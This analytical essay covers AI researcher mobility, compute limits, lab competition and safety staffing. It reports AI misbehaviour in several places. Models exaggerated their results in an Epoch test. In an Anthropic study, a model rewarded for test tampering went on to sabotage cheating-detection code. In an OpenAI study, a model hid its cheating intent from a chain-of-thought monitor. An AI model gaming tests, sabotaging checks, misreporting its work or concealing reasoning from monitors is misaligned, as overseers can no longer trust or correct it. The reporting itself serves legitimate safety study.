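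Combined output does rise if the researchers move to a lab with more computing power. If the hiring lab starts with four times as much as the other, the same transfer raises combined output by about 2.8%.

*The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes a similar case in weather forecasting in the 1950s. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby left the United States for Stockholm and invited foreign colleagues to join him. Sweden also built what was briefly the world's fastest computer, and in 1954 it became the first country to produce real-time computer forecasts. A group at Tokyo University was publishing good research on the same methods, but Japan's weather agency had no suitable computer until 1959. Almost a dozen of the group's students emigrated to American universities. The agency began issuing computer forecasts within the year after getting its computer, so a lack of machines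 probably held Japan back more than a lack of talent.

The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, which understates what a few of them can do. Suppose a lab wastes a fifth of its computing power on failed runs, and one experienced leader halves the waste. The lab's useful computing power rises by an eighth, from 80% to 90% of the total, and its output rises by about 6%. A lab with 1,000 researchers would have to hire 125 more to get the same gain. This helps explain the extraordinary pay, though the advantage lasts only until others learn to avoid the same failures.

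### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The ceiling of 2 comes from an assumption that researchers can't easily replace computing power. They may be able to, by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is 0.5 in the formula above. At zero, a lab needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions, so extra researchers alone add nothing. Above 1, adding researchers can raise output without limit.

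In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the real elasticity from data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the labs responded by increasing computing power per researcher so much that the estimated elasticity was 2.58. With that value and the same equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the result by 1.47, and having ten times as many would multiply it by about 4.6.

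But labs may have had to buy those chips, because as the largest models grow, researchers need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts experiments near the size of the lab's largest models instead of raw computing power. Each of these experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

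The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training. This holds the number of large experiments constant, which is a serious problem because their method depends on how that number changes. The one-third figure may also be far too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu are co-authors of this paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests asking lab managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Such a survey would be inexpensive and more informative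 than another analysis of the same 27 observations.

Other estimates mostly imply a ceiling, though they don't measure AI labs directly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83), taken largely from models of economic growth. This elasticity describes how well computers running AI researchers can replace human researchers, and it leaves out the chips needed for experiments. If it applied to experiments too, it would raise the ceiling in the simple formula from 2 to about 3. An elasticity of 0.83 would raise the ceiling to almost 30, so a small error in the elasticity can change the result a lot.

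For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The researchers expected the computing power available for experiments to limit progress, but believed that so much extra thinking could get more out of each experiment. This suggests that research labor can substitute for computing power, but only to a limited degree, at least in the short run. Given more time, researchers can develop methods that need fewer large experiments.

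The field's rapid growth matters more to the overall pace of AI development than whether a particular researcher works for OpenAI or Anthropic, unless that researcher is one of the few who can prevent a great deal of waste. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each year staff at frontier labs grows by a factor of two to three, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. A lab with 1,000 people that grows by a factor of 2.5 in a year adds about four people a day.

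### Google DeepMind's delay and recovery

Google DeepMind fell behind in the summer of 2026, lost several of its most senior researchers, and was back at the top within three months. In May Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still hadn't released the model when Nolan wrote about the delays on August 10. Engineers traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google gave coding too little priority. One said that months pass before a company notices such a mistake, and by then the response "becomes political".

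Noam Shazeer announced his departure in June 2026, about a year after the mistake, so his leaving can't have caused the mistake, although it may have lengthened the delay. Staff said frustration at being behind was one reason people left, so the delay probably also contributed to the departures.

After Jeff Dean left Google and Demis Hassabis changed roles in August, some former Google staff wrote the company off. "Pour one out for the big G, it's so over," wrote Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer at Google, in a post quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Twelve weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' index of model performance, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), though only selected users had access to it. Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18 and ranked third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google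 had largely fixed the weakness its engineers complained about, since Neon performed about as well as Anthropic's best models as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

The effect of the departures from Google is not yet clear, because a lab can benefit for some time from the decisions of people who have left. Google said in August that it had already begun training Gemini 4, so Dean and Oriol Vinyals probably influenced its design, and Shazeer may have too. The models that Google starts to design in 2027 will be a better test, but even then nobody will know what the same people would have achieved if they had stayed.

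The recovery shows that DeepMind could lose all three of Gemini's technical leaders in seven weeks and still finish and release a leading model. Google had its own chips, a large staff and plenty of money, and it had made coding a higher priority. Google attributed the unusually high score of an earlier Gemini 4 model, Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google was unlikely to credit people who had just left, but its explanation fits the timing. The summer's trouble also began with a choice about what to work on, and the managers who make such choices may affect a lab's progress more than any one researcher.

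### What Meta got for its money

In 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on its stake in Scale AI and about $72 billion on data centers and other capital projects, and offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its new AI group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the group. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

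That is a large gain, but Llama 4 Maverick was a year old and had disappointed users. The whole field was also becoming more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability has been falling each year by a factor of between 1.5, for small models, and ten. Meta therefore improved at least as fast as the field, but it was behind, so much of its improvement could come from learning what its rivals already knew. One would expect this from hiring people who had built the rivals' models.

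By August 2026, Meta's best model ranked above all of Google's, which would have seemed unlikely a year earlier. By November, Google had overtaken Meta, which no longer had a model in the top three. Meta's spending appears to have made it a serious competitor, but not the leader. One or two Chinese labs also ranked above Google in August, though the highest pay reported in China was around 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year, compared with $75 million at Meta. Meta also got its chips and its new researchers at the same time, so the results can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

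The field as a whole gained less than Meta did. OpenAI lost seven researchers to Meta's new group in June 2025 and released GPT-5 in August without visible delay, though most of the work was presumably finished before they left. The clearest gain to the field was that one more well-funded company could train a competitive model.

### How training methods spread in China

Some of the most specific accounts of researchers taking know-how to new employers are about Chinese labs. Wallstreetcn compares these moves to a leading chef changing restaurants. The recipe spreads and no restaurant stays ahead for long, but the number of good restaurants grows. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more in computing power, so a new hire who knows which experiments will fail can save a company a lot of money.

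The most relevant case is the GLM-4.5 contributor who moved from Zhipu to Moonshot AI in 2026 and worked on post-training for coding agents there. According to an industry insider, the technical report on Moonshot's K3 model lists this researcher as an author. Zhipu still had its code, data and remaining staff. If Moonshot gained more than Zhipu lost, the move raised the overall pace of AI development.

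It is hard to say how much Moonshot gained from the move, because an author list doesn't show what would have happened without a particular researcher. Zhipu had already published a report on GLM-4.5 and let anyone download the model's weights, so Moonshot could have learned a good deal without hiring anyone. Moonshot was also strong in this area before the move. Cursor had already chosen Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model as the basis for a leading coding agent.

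Zhou Chang, who had led pre-training for multimodal models at Alibaba, left for ByteDance in the second half of 2024. Wallstreetcn credits him with a rapid breakthrough that laid the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. The outlet doesn't describe what he changed, and ByteDance also had far more money and video data than most competitors.

Some companies hire mainly to slow a rival down. An employee of one large company told Wallstreetcn that it had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was approaching all of them. It encouraged those who wouldn't join to start their own companies and offered to help them find investors. Such a move can benefit the company behind it even if it slows AI development overall.

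According to one of its employees, ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important areas of research, so that one can take over if a rival hires everyone on the other. This reduces disruption, but it is expensive. Unless the two teams try different approaches, ByteDance is paying twice for much of the same work and leaving other companies with fewer people to hire.

### Studies of star employees

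Researchers have studied the effects of such moves and losses much more carefully in other professions. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda followed 1,052 star analysts at Wall Street investment banks from 1988 to 1996. On average, those who changed employers performed worse immediately and for at least five years. The decline was greatest for analysts who went to a weaker bank or moved alone. Those who moved between equally strong banks did worse for two years. Those who joined a stronger bank or brought colleagues showed no significant decline.

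Part of what looks like individual talent therefore comes from the team and the employer. AI researchers also depend on colleagues and on internal software that took years to build, so labs have good reason to hire groups, as Meta did with three people from OpenAI's Zurich office. A two-year dip in performance after a move would span several generations of models. But the analysts' rankings were based on investors' votes, which might reflect a bank's reputation, whereas a lab's reputation doesn't affect whether a training method works on its chips.

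*Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) studied the regular co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5% to 8%, and the decline lasted. Sudden deaths are better evidence than resignations of how losing a researcher affects colleagues, because people often resign from teams that are already in trouble. But a death also removes the scientist's knowledge from the field, whereas Shazeer took his to OpenAI, so his move should do less harm to the field even if the loss to his old team is similar.

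However, Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that after a star's death, people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more in that star's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. An eminent person can evidently discourage outsiders from trying other ideas. A lab that loses a famous leader might benefit in the same way, although nobody has shown that this happened at DeepMind.

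The closest parallel to AI researchers changing labs comes from a study of 9,483 elite life scientists by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Bhaven Sampat, *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (2012). When a scientist moved, researchers near the old workplace kept citing the scientist's earlier papers as often as before, while researchers near the new one cited them more. But companies near the old workplace cited the work less in their patents. Commercial know-how, which is most of what AI researchers take with them, seems to depend more on having the person nearby.

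### Is AI reducing the need for human researchers?

All of this could change if AI systems do more of the research. In the simple formula, AI adds to research labour (L) without anyone changing jobs. If it quadrupled research labour while the number of chips stayed the same, output would rise from 1 to 1.6, and 10% more labour would then raise output by only 1.9%, compared with 4.8% at the start. If AI can do the same work as the scarce researchers, hiring them will matter less and chips will matter more.

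If AI can do only part of their work, they may matter more. Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and calculates the most that research capacity could grow if AI labour were unlimited:

maximum growth = 1 / (1 − a)^(1 / (1 − s))

Here a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI can do half of the tasks and s is 0.61, research capacity can grow to about six times its original level. If the tasks can't replace one another at all (s = 0), it can only double. The tasks that still need humans limit research capacity, so people who are good at them become very valuable. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Many people who have worked in research would share this intuition.

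Evidence on how much AI is speeding up the labs is mixed, even within Google. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon also listed DeepMind's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

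In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true. Research problems tend to get harder, so a lab might need increasing help from AI just to keep a steady pace. DeepMind had also released newer models by then. But the October report deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes newer figures, because it included measurements and the interview was a general remark.

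Anthropic appears to be getting more help from AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous rate (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous rate depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

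Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

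METR's tests of public models show where AI is strong. They measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time is more reliable than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

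Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar problem in an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

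The research group Epoch AI ran the test closest to a reinforcement learning specialist's work. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both exaggerated their success when they wrote up the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method. This is only one task, and models are improving quickly. Still, the results suggest that AI is taking over carrying out experiments faster than deciding which ones to do, which is mainly what labs pay their most expensive researchers for.

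Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point gain in capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on the index they use. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models had gained 16 points. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which is below the 15% required.

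METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. People tend to overestimate such gains, so the true figure is probably lower. A doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point. But the researchers think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Tadepalli's different model produced such an acceleration in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

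Labs are already using a larger share of their chips to run AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chips that are running agents can't also run a new recruit's experiments. Researchers whose main skill is running experiments will increasingly have to compete with agents for computing power, though a researcher who can direct many agents well may be worth the computing power those agents use.

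## Does competition for staff strengthen or weaken safety work?

Researchers who are hard to replace can press a lab to be more careful, and can leave for a rival. Amodei believes this pushes the whole industry towards safer practice. Critics fear that labs will speed up development to attract recruits, and that the people most likely to object will leave. The evidence for either view is thin, but in the best-documented recent case, staff objected to Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon without success.

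Safety work here includes both research to make models behave as intended and a lab's rules on when to release a model and what customers may do with it.

### The "Race to the Top"

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which competition for staff spreads responsible practices. A lab adopts a practice, some candidates choose the lab because of it, and they tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", Amodei writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He had made a stronger claim in 2024, in remarks quoted by Fore, saying that a rival soon has "a team that's doing the same thing".

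The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Enough of the scarce researchers care about safety to choose an employer because of it.
2. They can tell which lab is safer.
3. Losing them costs a lab more than the safer practice would.
4. The lab then changes what it does, and not just what it tells candidates.

Some researchers clearly care about safety, but nobody has measured how many would turn down a better offer over it. Even Amodei reportedly doubts the motives of some newer staff.

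Candidates have difficulty judging a lab from outside. They can read its policies and ask friends who work there, but those friends may not know much either. For example, many Google employees did not know in the spring of 2026 that their company was negotiating with the Pentagon.

How much losing staff hurts a lab depends on who leaves. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might give way to ten people it couldn't easily replace. Most safety researchers probably don't have that leverage, since a lab can usually release a model on time without them.

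Amodei doesn't name a company that changed its policy in his account of the practice. The best candidate dates from September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so competition for recruits was at most one of the reasons. If a rival follows Anthropic's newest practice, which gives outside evaluators employee-like access, it too may be responding to government, because a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry.

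Amodei admits a tension in the theory, since a leading lab can do more to make the others improve, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. Amodei now wants legislation too, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so he evidently doesn't think recruitment pressure is enough.

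### The case that competition weakens safety

Competition for staff could also weaken safety work, because many researchers want to work on the best model. DeepMind apparently lost people when it fell behind, and a lab that held a model back for safety might lose researchers for the same reason.

The highest bids also go to people who make models more capable. When Zuckerberg listed 11 recruits in June 2025, none of the work he credited to them was safety research. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to manage its most serious risks, offering $555,000 a year plus equity. The equity is unlikely to close the gap with Meta's largest packages, which averaged $75 million a year. OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic for the post, so competition can also take safety staff away from the lab best known for safety.

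Competition can make the leader relax its own rules as well. In February 2026, *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company reasoned in part that stopping alone made little sense while rivals pressed ahead, though this was competition over models more than over staff.

The last step in the argument is that people who object leave, so the remaining staff object less. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them would oppose a risky decision. If the lab makes that decision and 100 of the objectors resign along with 40 other people, the share of objectors falls from 20% to about 12% (100 of 860). If those 100 all join a rival that had the same size and make-up, the share there rises from 20% to about 27%. The field still has the same number of objectors, but fewer of them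 work at the lab that took the risk.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman analyzed this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Economists tend to trust exit, because a company that loses customers has a reason to improve.

Hirschman noticed that an organization may not improve when people leave it. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railways lost their most effective critics. The government covered the lost revenue, so the departures put little pressure on managers. A rich lab that can replace most of the staff who leave is in a similar position.

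A threat to leave, however, can strengthen voice. It works best when it comes from someone who would prefer to stay, whose departure would hurt the lab, and who says exactly what would change their mind. The job market makes AI researchers' threats to leave credible, but it also makes leaving easier than a long internal fight.

Groups find it harder to make such a threat. If it depends on ten senior people holding firm, and each is 90% likely to, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten will. Turner thought Google could break up a group by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. The plan therefore included only Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

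Staying has its own risk. Hirschman described officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, listened politely, but discounted what they said because it was predictable.

### Google and the Pentagon

In 2018, thousands of Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. In response, Google chose not to renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025, it removed that promise from its principles.

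A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful" uses of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its contract's bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI and xAI signed, and Turner, who worked on safety research at DeepMind, set out to stop Google from doing the same.

Turner tried nearly every way an employee can press a company to change. A petition asking Dean to intervene gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two. Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits that Google could accept. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts. Two seats would go to the cloud business, and delays would be limited to ten days. Executives could overrule the body but would have to disclose this to all AI employees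 in a yearly report.

Demis Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. They referred Turner to members of their teams, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner never received an assessment. This is one side's account, from someone who lost the argument, but it is unusually detailed.

When news of a likely Pentagon deal leaked in April, about 600 employees signed a letter asking Google chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse it. Google signed the deal within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the letter later reached around 1,000 signatures.

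The contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract gave somewhat more protection, though OpenAI had published only a small part of it.

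The dispute was mainly about military ethics, but it was also about control of AI systems. Developers watch for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought. Turner argues that Google can't do this on a classified network that sends nothing back to it, and that the military has no trained staff doing it instead. A misbehaving model would then be harder to catch in one of the places where it could do the most harm. The military could train its own monitors, but the contract apparently doesn't require it to.

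### Why the protest failed

Turner left in June 2026 without another job, after declining an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. According to Business Today (2026), Mayrhofer complained that nobody inside the company was debating or communicating the agreement. The outlet also reported that DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch had left, but Turner described Kirsch as a current employee in a later essay. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

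Only three resignations are known, compared with 1,000 signatures. Others may have left without giving a reason, but most of the objectors seem to have stayed and kept objecting, and Google ignored them. The Google case doesn't fit the theory that objectors leave and the objections then stop.

Several things had changed since 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs had weakened tech workers generally. Google could also point out that its competitors had signed, and it had seen how the Pentagon treated the one that refused.

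Turner mainly hoped that Dean would threaten to resign. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. The two had lunch in March, and Turner has kept the details private. He infers from the contract's lack of binding terms that Dean never made the threat, but Google might have signed even if Dean had. No public information connects Dean's departure in August to the contract.

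The protest did have some effect on the Pentagon. *The New York Times* reported in March that some officials there were reluctant to rely on Google because of Maven and the legal brief, and feared that the company would pull out again.

OpenAI conceded more than Google did. Its Pentagon deal led to dissent among staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Altman later called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff may have more influence when customers are angry about the same thing, though two companies are too few to be sure.

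### What refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, at first claimed that contractors had to stop using Anthropic's model Claude even for civilian work. He withdrew the claim, but Turner thinks it had already frightened business customers. Anthropic sued, and a judge called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

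The cost did not stop Anthropic's rapid growth. Pentagon contracts were a small part of its business, and a company that depended on the government would have suffered much more.

Amodei's theory predicts that the refusal also helped Anthropic recruit. Several well-known DeepMind researchers chose Anthropic in June, soon after Google signed. But Anthropic's stock was also rising sharply, so the timing doesn't show that the refusal attracted anyone.

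### What changed at Google

The Pentagon agreement remains in place, and Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. However, it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, which suggests that some limits remain when the use is obvious beforehand. Under an agreement covering all lawful uses, reviewers don't know the specific uses in advance.

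DeepMind's British staff then turned to collective bargaining, and in May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognize them. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported 98% support among CWU members at DeepMind, rather than among all its staff. The unions want Google to restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

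Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation service. Union officials said management treated the talks as a formality. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing *Wired*, reported that the unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that can order a ballot. Recognition would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people.

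Winning the ballot may not get DeepMind employees what they want. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google holds that a union could bargain over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company accepts. British law largely supports Google on this, since compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays.

The staff's real power would come from being hard to replace. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about attrition and hasn't laid anyone off in years, whereas staff elsewhere at Google have faced cuts. London's non-competes may also have encouraged the union drive, because someone who faces up to a year out of the field after resigning has more reason to stay and organize. Britain's procedure for union recognition is a simpler explanation for the drive.

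Staff have made more progress on their right to criticize. When Liguori resigned, she published an employment contract that barred DeepMind researchers for life from disparaging the company. Such a clause restricts criticism and also makes resignation a weaker form of protest, because managers and the public may never learn why someone left. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that staff warned the clause could silence concerns about AI risk.

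Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google replied that it didn't apply the clause to former employees and had changed the contracts of new ones. Steinhorn reported that by December Google was considering amending the old contracts too. A single resignation followed by a public campaign achieved more on the clause than 1,000 signatures did on the Pentagon contract, though it also asked Google for much less.

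### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20%.

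OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to continue the same research. That August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the company's staff working on long-term risks had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

These departures fit Hirschman's account better than the Google case does. The people who cared most about safety had an attractive alternative, and OpenAI lost its strongest internal critics. But Leike could do more for safety research with Anthropic's support than he could at OpenAI without its backing, so the field may have gained from his move.

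OpenAI disbanded two more such groups, a team on readiness for AGI in October 2024 and a small "mission alignment" team in February 2026. It still does safety research and recruits for it, but disbanding a team removes a leader who can ask for computing power and complain publicly if the team doesn't get it. Anthropic also loses people over safety, including Jacob Coxon in 2026, the same year David Robinson left OpenAI.

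### Counting safety work

Labs don't regularly publish how many people work on safety. Google DeepMind's safety and alignment researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, but they didn't give a headcount.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. Even if all of them worked at the 10 companies that Zeki Data follows, they would make up less than 3% of the researchers and engineers there. Many work at nonprofits and universities, so the true share of full-time technical safety staff at these companies is lower. A lab that counts everyone who filters harmful requests or tests products would report far more safety staff.

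Publication counts have similar problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Such a count misses good safety research that a lab doesn't publish, and it doesn't show whether the lab uses the results it does publish.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. Its grades from December 2025 can be set beside Zeki's hiring ratios:

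| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | C+ |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | D |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | C |

The lab with the highest ratio shares the best grade, as Amodei would expect. But OpenAI got the same grade with a much lower ratio, and DeepMind got a better grade than Meta despite attracting fewer people for each one who left. Four companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and the ratios mostly reflect how fast each lab is growing. None of the companies graded got more than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

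METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic were more in-depth, but they covered automated research and its risks, and don't show whether hiring made the company safer. No published study seems to link staff moves to safety outcomes.

The share of computing power that safety researchers actually receive would be a more useful figure than headcount. The Superalignment team had famous leaders and a public promise of computing power, but reportedly still didn't get enough. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check this share without revealing any training methods.

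### When the same work is both

Reinforcement learning specialists are especially hard to classify as either safety or capabilities researchers. Leike co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. The work began as research on making models do what people want, and it also made them much easier to sell.

Stopping models from gaming their scores is the clearest current example. A coding agent that tampers with its tests is a bad product, so every lab has a commercial reason to prevent tampering. Such cheating may also be a warning of worse behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When asked to work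 on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Penalizing a model for thinking about cheating can make its cheating harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a second model could catch cheating by reading the first one's chain of thought. When they penalized the first model for thinking about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention.

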